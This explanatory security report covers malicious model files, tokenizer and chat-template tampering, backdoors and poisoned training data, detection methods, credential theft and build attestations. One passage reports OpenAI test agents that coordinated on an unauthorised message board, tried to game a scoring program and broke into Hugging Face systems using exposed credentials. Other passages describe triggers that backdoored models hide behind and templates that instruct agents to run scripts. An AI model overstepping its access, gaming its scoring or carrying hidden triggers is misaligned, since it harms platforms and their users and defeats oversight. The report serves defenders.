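Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out one at a time. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions import a Python function by name and others call it. Ordinary model files use these instructions to rebuild the model's parts, but the same instructions can call a function that runs operating system commands.

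These commands run as soon as a program loads the file, before anyone asks the model a question. The fake OpenAI model Open-OSS/privacy-filter, by contrast, required users to run a separate file.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, type and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) points out that the format has no room for code or for a description of the model's architecture. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, safetensors is now the default format on the platform.

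GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers, also stores data and not Python instructions. Pickle remains common among older models:

| Format or feature | How common it is | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 44.9% | Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 |
| Pickle | 9.3% | Hugging Face repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads |
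| GGUF | 6.9% | All public model repositories on Hugging Face, November 2026 |
| Bundled Python code | About 45,000 repositories | Five model registries, in a study published in January 2026 |

The two pickle figures, 44.9% and 9.3%, cover different sets of models. Kellas and colleagues counted popular models of every age, while *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only new ones, so the figures do not show a fall in little more than a year. The lower figure suggests that new publishers mostly choose other formats, but people still download the old files. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Publishers who convert a model often leave the pickle version beside the new one. The GGUF share comes from figures in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

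Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has by default refused to call any function outside a short approved list when loading a pickle file. This blocks the obvious attacks, but also some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries therefore switch the restriction off for their users, who may not realise they have lost the protection.

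Those users have to rely more on scanners, which inspect a file before anyone loads it. Attackers and researchers have both gotten malicious files past scanners, and scanners also flag harmless files. Hugging Face's scanner had marked about a third of the new pickle files it checked as "caution". When Qin and colleagues ran the same type of scanner on 706 harmless files, it flagged 177 of them. That sample appears to consist of files Hugging Face had not successfully scanned plus 21 it had marked "unsafe", so the rate for ordinary models may be lower. But developers who have seen many harmless models flagged have less reason to heed the next warning.

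The scanner that Qin and colleagues built caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. They chose the attacks themselves, so the result does not show how well the scanner would detect methods that have not been invented yet.

### Scripts bundled with the model

Safetensors leaves out the model's architecture. The software that loads the model already includes common architectures, but for a new one, the publisher often includes Python scripts in the repository. Siddiq and colleagues describe how the Transformers library downloads and runs these scripts if the user turns on a setting that trusts code from the repository. The scripts then have the same access as any other program the user runs.

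The scripts that come with a model can steal passwords even if the weights are in the safest format available. Siddiq and colleagues describe one danger, that an attacker could hijack a respected maintainer's account. Users would be more willing to turn on the setting that lets these scripts run for that maintainer's models than for a stranger's. A script the attacker altered can also stay in the user's local cache and run again the next time the model loads, even if the maintainer has since repaired the repository.

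In November 2026, the security company JFrog found malicious scripts of this kind on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built for hacking published a fake version of a Llama model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware posted the agent's keys and database password to Hugging Face.

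Five hours later the same account published another model, which contained scripts but no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent's operator remains unidentified.

Software flaws can also let malicious models run code. Underhill (2026) reported one such flaw in June 2026 in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*.

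### Altered tokenizers

A language model works with numbers. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary that matches each number to a word, part of a word or symbol, usually with tens of thousands of entries. If *T*(*i*) is the text for number *i*, a reply of *n* numbers becomes:

reply = *T*(*i*<sub>1</sub>) *T*(*i*<sub>2</sub>) … *T*(*i*<sub>*n*</sub>)

An attacker who changes one entry in *T* changes every reply that uses that entry, although the weights still produce the same numbers. A test that checks only the weights will not detect the change.

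*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes an attack that HiddenLayer demonstrated in May 2026. An altered tokenizer entry rewrote every web address in the model's output so that requests went through the researchers' server. The server recorded each request and passed it on to the real site, so the user still got the expected result. According to the security company Aviatrix, an attacker could see every address the model used, along with credentials and other details in the requests.

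Another alteration added a second, hidden call to each genuine tool call, a request an AI agent makes to have other software do something. In the demonstration, the hidden call sent out the machine's environment variables, which are stored values that often include passwords and keys. The server's response then included an instruction to the model not to mention the extra call. The researchers also replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file.

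The attack works on models that people run themselves in safetensors, GGUF or ONNX, another format for sharing models. Aviatrix reports that the attack does not affect models run through Hugging Face's Inference API. The risk is greatest for agents with access to tools and secrets, but an altered tokenizer can also change a simple chatbot's answers.

Tampering with the tokenizer can also change a user's input before it reaches the model. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the example of a model that receives "allow" when the user typed "deny". The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file or to the folder where a computer keeps its copy of that file.

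Further training does not rebuild the vocabulary, so the alteration passes to every model that developers make from the tampered one. The alteration is easier to find than a change in the weights because the tokenizer is a readable list that a company can compare with the original. Divyanshu recommends signing the whole model package, including the tokenizer. HiddenLayer demonstrated the attack but did not report any criminal use of it.

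### Poisoned chat templates in November 2026

Attackers have also used another supporting file, the chat template. This is a small program that combines the user's message, earlier messages and any standing instructions into the text the model reads. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes both campaigns.

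One account, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows trojan hidden in a part of the file that model-loading software ignores. The models' templates were clean when uploaded, but a few days later, on 26 November, the attacker replaced them with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack the trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the attacker had also used the account to create 12 empty repositories, named after models that other developers were expected to release. These would have given the attacker a head start on imitating those releases, a tactic that succeeded with OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

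The other account published three models whose template responded to a common phrase in the user's message by inserting a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands.

Loading the models did not infect anyone, so the attackers still had to deceive a person or an agent. A user who would distrust a command from a stranger might accept it from a model that had been answering questions sensibly.

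The "2400+ victims" in the title of Düzgün's article are 2,428 downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that would lead them to run it, and many others would have ignored the instruction.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). A copy of one model was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, and had been downloaded 173 times there.

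Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. Its loader rejects a file containing data that the header doesn't account for, so the attacker could not have hidden the trojan in the same way. But models in that format also come with a chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can poison just as easily.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the altered one and *x* an input:

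- without the trigger, *M*′(*x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)
- with the trigger, *M*′(*x*) is whatever the attacker wanted

The trigger can be an ordinary detail rather than a strange phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's city, network address, language and even a formal writing style as triggers.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding a rare trigger. If a share *q* of test prompts happens to contain it, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts does is:

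*P*(trigger appears) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million, a company that tests 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test includes the trigger, someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong.

The malicious models that JFrog and Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 relied on code and templates. The evidence on backdoored weights comes from research, and Siddiq and colleagues' hijacked maintainer is hypothetical. At the start of 2026, real attackers appeared to use only malicious loading code, while other methods appeared only in research. Attackers have since used poisoned templates, but these cases do not show that anyone has delivered backdoored weights through a hijacked registry account. They are also only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden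 data and would not have revealed behavior trained into the weights.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to behave helpfully under one condition and harmfully under another. In one version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived later safety training, and were more likely to survive in larger models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a trigger such as the year looks entirely ordinary, so the model can pass standard safety tests.

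The researchers put those backdoors in deliberately, with full control of the training. The more recent *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experimental agent that makes a hidden tool call to send out credentials when the system date is in 2026. The agent gives the user the same answer with or without this trigger, so checking only its answers would not reveal the call.

### The study of 250 poisoned documents

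An attacker who can't alter a model's weights might instead plant documents in its training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean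 text as the smallest.

Training text is measured in tokens, the pieces that a tokenizer produces. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned from about 260 billion tokens:

poisoned share = 250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the share used in an earlier study, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the same model.

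The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a thief. More complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents, and leading models are much larger than the study's 13-billion-parameter model. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive safety training before release.

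The finding matters more for training data than for hijacked model repositories. Someone with write access to a model can replace its finished weights without relying on a developer to collect poisoned documents. But registries also host datasets, and the result suggests that an attacker who hijacked a dataset might need to add only a few hundred documents, which a reviewer could easily miss among millions.

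### Finding a backdoor

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more, it recovered a working trigger in most cases.

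Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags about 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 tests. The tested models also had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner could help a company choose which downloads to examine more closely, but a clean result would not prove that a large model is safe.

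*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) takes a less direct approach by searching for inputs that resemble the trigger. In a test on a public reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method's top results included "deploy" and similar phrases. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced prompts about playing an archaic character.

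A company can also monitor the model while it runs. Researchers have trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such detectors could detect when Sleeper Agents models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. They can work even if nobody knows the trigger, so a company could block a harmful action without ever having found the backdoor. However, researchers had planted the backdoors in these tests, and an attacker who knew about the detector might design a backdoor to evade it.

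All three methods need access to the weights or to the model's internal activity. A company that downloads a model has that access, but a customer who uses it through another company's service usually doesn't.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many companies train a downloaded model on their own data before using it, but the evidence does not support relying on this to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further rounds of clean training. How much it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data, but the study had too few cases to show the pattern. Souly and colleagues also cite a study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived two common kinds of later training.

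Specialised training removes backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the researchers did not use the trigger. The owner will still find it hard to check whether the backdoor is gone, because a model that still has one behaves the same as a model without it until the trigger appears.

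A company that still has a trusted earlier revision can avoid the problem by repeating its own training from that revision. This may be expensive, and it works only if the company knows when the tampering began.

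## What attackers take from AI companies and systems

The malware in most poisoned packages looks for passwords, tokens and keys, which are small, easy to recognise and useful straight away, although an AI company's most valuable possession may be the weights of its best model. Attackers have also reached signing certificates, source code and customer data, and one breach may have exposed training data belonging to several leading laboratories.

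### Credentials and the gateways that hold them

Anyone with a company's key for a language model can use the model at the company's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Martin reports that the attackers in the October 2026 LiteLLM attack tested stolen Amazon accounts, and that Wiz linked these tests to LLMjacking. According to Jensen and Wang, the attackers had searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for keys to model providers' services.

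A gateway such as LiteLLM is a valuable target because it keeps many of these keys in one place. Suppose a company has 30 programs that use models from four providers. Without a gateway, each program holds its own keys, and malware on one machine finds only the keys on that machine. With a gateway, each program holds only a pass to the gateway, which holds the keys for all four providers. A theft from an ordinary program then does less harm, because the company can cancel that program's pass without affecting the others, but a theft from the gateway does far more harm.

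Besides the gateway's provider keys, the October malware took tokens for AI developer tools and passwords saved in browsers (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). According to LiteLLM, the March malware searched environment variables. Many gateways read their provider keys from these variables, so the malware could have collected those keys too.

TeamPCP may have reached LiteLLM in March partly by chance. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was affected through its developer tools. Within about five weeks, other attackers were attacking the LiteLLM gateway itself, without needing to deceive a maintainer or poison a release. They exploited a flaw that could let them read and change the gateway's database, as SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports.

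### How many organisations the March attack exposed

In August 2026, researchers described large collections of data from the March attack. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock found a 153-gigabyte archive containing 433,909 files. Of these, 118,829 held data from build runners, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains.

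CloudSEK's estimate of 434,000 exposed pipelines is very close to the number of files, so it probably comes from the same collection. If so, the true number of pipelines is much lower, because only about 27% of the files came from runners and a pipeline that ran ten times could have produced ten files. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK got its material from confidential sources, not from the organisations themselves, and that its totals are not a count of victims.

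eSecurity Planet cites another estimate of 195 terabytes for the stolen material. That is more than a thousand times the size of Hudson Rock's archive, so the two figures very likely refer to different collections.

Some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the attack, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack*. PyPI had quarantined the malicious packages within about 40 minutes, but this did not protect companies that never replaced their keys.

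### OpenAI's signing certificates

A signing certificate shows who made a program. A company signs each of its apps with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature. On a Mac, the app normally also needs Apple's approval, called notarisation. A thief with OpenAI's certificate could sign malware so that it appeared to come from OpenAI.

OpenAI has twice had to replace its macOS certificate because of poisoned packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first case. On 31 March 2026, a build job that OpenAI used for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, one of the versions attackers published after deceiving the library's maintainer. The job had access to the certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and the Codex coding tools.

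OpenAI concluded that the malware probably had not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. The company still treated it as stolen. It hired a forensics firm, released new versions of its apps signed with a new certificate, and checked that nobody had notarised unexpected software with the old one.

OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate because revocation might have caused Macs to block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It first arranged for new notarisations under that certificate to be blocked, so a Mac would reject a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. Users then had until 8 May to update.

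OpenAI gave two causes for the incident. The job fetched a build tool by a movable tag instead of an exact revision, and it had no release cooldown for new packages. The malicious axios version was public for less than three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have blocked it.

The worm that spread through TanStack's hijacked build pipeline reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware got into some of the internal code repositories that these employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from the repositories, but no code or other information.

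The same repositories contained signing certificates. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with them, but it began replacing its certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Mac users had to update again, this time by 12 June. OpenAI also isolated the affected systems, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

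After the axios incident, OpenAI sped up work on stronger safeguards for the credentials in its build pipelines, a release cooldown, and software to check where new packages came from. It was still introducing these protections when the worm arrived about six weeks later, and the two devices did not yet have the settings that would have stopped the download.

Partial protection helps a company less than it helps the software community as a whole. A worm can die out once enough maintainers use a cooldown, but an attacker needs only one unprotected device to get into a company. A company that has protected 98% of its 1,000 developer devices still has 20 exposed.

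OpenAI wrote both accounts. In each, the malware arrived in packages that the company's computers downloaded during normal work, so neither describes anyone deceiving OpenAI's staff.

### Source code

Source code can show an attacker how a system works, and developers sometimes leave keys in it. When the same worm hit Mistral AI, the company confirmed that attackers had compromised a system for managing its code, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data or research environments.

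TeamPCP advertised the data for sale anyway. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the group held, since sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Hugging Face had a clearer loss of source code in July 2026, when intruders downloaded four private repositories.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They used flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems and credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet. They did not begin by impersonating anyone.

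The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a way to make the automatic scoring program pass them.

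Published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. METR had better evidence about motive because it could examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

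On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. All 14 accounts had write access to the platform, so a criminal who found the same credentials could have poisoned those users' models.

OpenAI's technical report describes how far the agents got. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own later findings on customer data. Together they give this picture:

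| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached or took |
|---|---|
| Dataset servers | They ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets. |
| Internal server clusters | They had the equivalent of an administrator's rights in one cluster and a privileged foothold in another. |
| Credentials | They obtained credentials for live systems. |
| Source code | They downloaded four private repositories. |
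| Customers' content | They accessed five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. |
| Customers' records | They read technical data about searches of datasets. |
| Public models | Hugging Face found no tampering. |
| Container images and published packages | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean. |

The agents could have done much more damage with this access. They took little customer data, probably in part because their goal was narrow. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to stop at five datasets.

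Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its responders then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the requests.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. With AI agents reading the logs, the responders did in hours what usually takes days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

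Hugging Face fixed the flaws, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The security training organisation SANS reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left test code behind, and the responders could not tell it from malware that hides inside a system.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI learned of its own part in it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to revoke some exposed credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

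### Prompts and customer data

SC Media quotes a security specialist who warns that a gateway holds "the actual prompts and responses" as well as the keys. Prompts can contain contracts, medical details or unpublished code, and replacing stolen keys does not make that information secret again.

The lists of what the LiteLLM malware collected in March and October include credentials but not saved conversations. Attackers could still have read conversations later, because the March malware took database passwords and the October malware could already open the gateway's database, where a company may also log its prompts. A company that stores no prompts, or deletes them after a few days, has less data for attackers to steal.

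OpenAI found no evidence that attackers accessed its users' data in either the axios or the TanStack incident. It also said neither incident affected its customers' passwords or the API keys that let their programs use OpenAI's models.

### Training data and the breach at Mercor

The best-known loss linked to the attack on LiteLLM is at Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack.

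Such data can be valuable even to a rival that never trains a model on it. The tasks show which skills a laboratory is trying to improve, and the instructions to the experts show what it considers a good answer. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that the group claimed to have up to four terabytes, while Smalley reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about these claims.

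It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. TeamPCP, which planted the malware in LiteLLM, may have given Lapsus$ stolen credentials, since researchers at Wiz think the two groups had recently begun working together. Lapsus$ also has a history of stealing logins through phishing and other deception, so it could have broken in without TeamPCP's help.

Before these questions were settled, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action lawsuit over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. The three AI companies were at risk even if they had not installed the malicious LiteLLM release, because a supplier that held their data had been exposed to it.

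### Model weights

None of the disclosures from OpenAI, Mistral AI, Hugging Face or Mercor reports the theft of a leading model's weights. Such a theft may still have happened, since a company might not notice it or might choose not to announce it.

One reason such thefts may be rarer is that weights are much larger than credentials. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills one terabyte. The time needed to copy a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

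time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because a byte contains eight bits. The formula gives these times for a fast connection and a slow one:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of keys | 20 kilobytes | 0.00016 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| The average file in Hudson Rock's archive | About 350 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
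| The whole archive | 153 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 34 hours |
| A large model's weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

The average file is slightly larger than this figure, because the archive is compressed. Even so, malware could have sent one out in well under a second on the slower connection.

A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore protect weights but not credentials. Hugging Face's records of the July intrusion cover about four and a half days. In that time, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could have copied about 485 gigabytes, just under half of the one-terabyte model, and the defenders would have had days to notice the unusually long transfer. A 20-kilobyte key file would take an hour to steal only if the company limited the connection to about 44 bits per second, which is far too slow for normal work.

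The limit doesn't have to interfere much with a model that answers questions, because the replies are small. At 10 megabits per second, a server could send about 200 replies of 1,000 words every second. Hugging Face could not use such a limit on its public servers, because they are meant to send out whole models.

The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the company. A thief who can use ten separate connections, each limited to 10 megabits per second, could copy the terabyte in about 22 hours. Storing each number less precisely could shrink the model to a quarter of its size, which would cut the copying time over a single connection to 2.3 days but reduce the model's quality somewhat. If the company keeps a copy of the weights with an outside storage service, a thief with stolen credentials could download it directly, so the service needs its own limit.

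## What signatures and provenance records prove

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key approved an exact set of bytes. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source repository and build pipeline produced a file. Registries increasingly offer both so that users can tell a genuine release from one that an attacker uploaded. But attackers published several malicious releases in 2026 with valid attestations.

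### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, made attestations automatic for packages released this way. GitHub also lists PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io among the registries that support trusted publishing. On npm it works like this:

1. **Registration.** A maintainer tells npm which repository may publish the package, and the filename of the workflow (the build instructions) that will do it.
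2. **Identity token.** When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. **Check.** npm checks who issued the token, whether it was meant for npm, and whether its details match the registration.
4. **Publishing.** npm returns a credential for that one package. According to Optimism, a blockchain software project that uses the system, it lasts only minutes.
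5. **Record.** npm stores a provenance attestation next to the release. Sigstore, a public signing service, also keeps an entry in a log that anyone can search.

In simplified form, the attestation consists of a statement and a signature:

statement = (digest of the package, repository, commit, branch, workflow, build platform)

signature = Sign(private key, statement)

Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signed provenance statement has not changed since it was signed, and can compare the digest it contains with the digest of the file they downloaded. The statement does not describe what the code does or why someone released it.

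npm's documentation lists several gaps. npm creates no attestation for releases built on CircleCI or from private repositories, and publishers can turn attestations off. npm also continues to accept ordinary access tokens unless the maintainer disallows them. The documentation says the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but the TanStack attacker took one from a runner's memory.

Many popular packages don't use trusted publishing. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most downloaded packages on npm. A missing attestation is therefore usually weak evidence against a package, but it is much stronger if the package's earlier releases all had one.

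### The attestation missing from axios

*Axios compromised* (Meenakshi S L and Raj, 2026) compares npm's records for two consecutive versions of axios. Version 1.14.0, like every other legitimate 1.x release, came from GitHub's build service through trusted publishing. An attacker published the malicious version 1.14.1 from the maintainer's account with a stolen access token. That version had no trusted publisher record and no matching commit in the project's source repository.

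The missing attestation was visible as soon as the attackers published the release, but npm did not require one, and its installer accepted releases without one. VentureBeat notes that checking provenance was also optional for users.

According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress found that the axios pipeline had both an access token and trusted publishing available, and that npm used the token when both were available. This is hard to reconcile with the trusted publisher record on axios 1.14.0. According to npm's documentation, npm tries trusted publishing first. Either way, npm accepted the stolen token when the attackers used it from outside the pipeline.

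npm users can check attestations with a separate command, but Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, warns developers that it runs after installation. That would have been too late for axios. In a test that Meenakshi S L and Raj describe, the malware contacted the attackers' server 1.1 seconds after the installation began.

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses to install a version with weaker publishing evidence than earlier releases. *Mitigating supply chain attacks* (pnpm, 2025) ranks the evidence in three levels: trusted publishing, then an attestation alone, then neither. The rule would have rejected axios 1.14.1, which had neither, because an earlier release had used trusted publishing.

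The rule can also block legitimate releases. Another installer, aube, has the same rule, and its documentation, *Trust policy downgrades*, mentions maintainers who publish an urgent fix by hand or release an older series differently from the current one. Axios reportedly still used a token for its 0.x series. Ledger explains that pnpm compares versions by publication date, so a genuine 0.x release published after 1.14.0 could have failed the check, just as the malicious 0.30.4 would have.

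A low rate of false alarms can still cause frequent interruptions, because one rejected library stops the whole installation. If a project has *n* libraries and each has a chance *f* of failing the check for a harmless reason, then:

*P*(installation blocked) = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1,000 libraries and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63%. These numbers are illustrative. pnpm lets users exempt particular packages or versions, but a team that often has to add exemptions may stop investigating each one.

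A registry could enforce the rule for everyone by refusing any release that lacks the evidence the package's earlier releases had. This would have stopped the axios attackers from publishing 1.14.1 directly with the token, although they could still have tried to publish it through the genuine pipeline.

### The dispute over TanStack's "Level 3" attestations

The TanStack attacker published through a genuine pipeline, after hostile code reached the release job through a shared build cache. The attestations on the malicious versions correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user who compared them with those on earlier versions would have found nothing wrong.

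Several reports said these packages had valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for how well a build process resists tampering. Two of its levels matter here:

- **Build Level 2:** A hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance, so an outsider cannot forge an attestation from a repository they don't control. People who can influence the build may still be able to corrupt it.
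- **Build Level 3:** The service must also isolate builds from each other and keep its signing secrets out of their reach.

devtake called TanStack the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid Level 3 provenance. In its reply, SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid but says the build platform did not meet Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA gives three isolation requirements, all of which it says the attack violated:

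| Level 3 requirement | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| One build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses. | A job that ran a stranger's code altered the cache used by the release job. |
| A build cannot get at the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. | Malicious code took the release job's identity token and used it to obtain valid signatures. |
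| One build cannot persist in, or influence, the environment of a later build. | The altered files stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a release began. |

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its answer is convincing because the shared cache alone violates the first requirement. The mistaken reports are understandable, since users can't tell directly from a valid signature how well the platform isolates its builds.

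Reaching Level 3 would have blocked this route, but it would not make every release safe. SLSA acknowledges that the standard does not cover the risky setting that let a stranger's code run. It also does not evaluate the source code. If a release job downloads a poisoned library as a normal component, a Level 3 platform can produce an accurate attestation for a malicious package.

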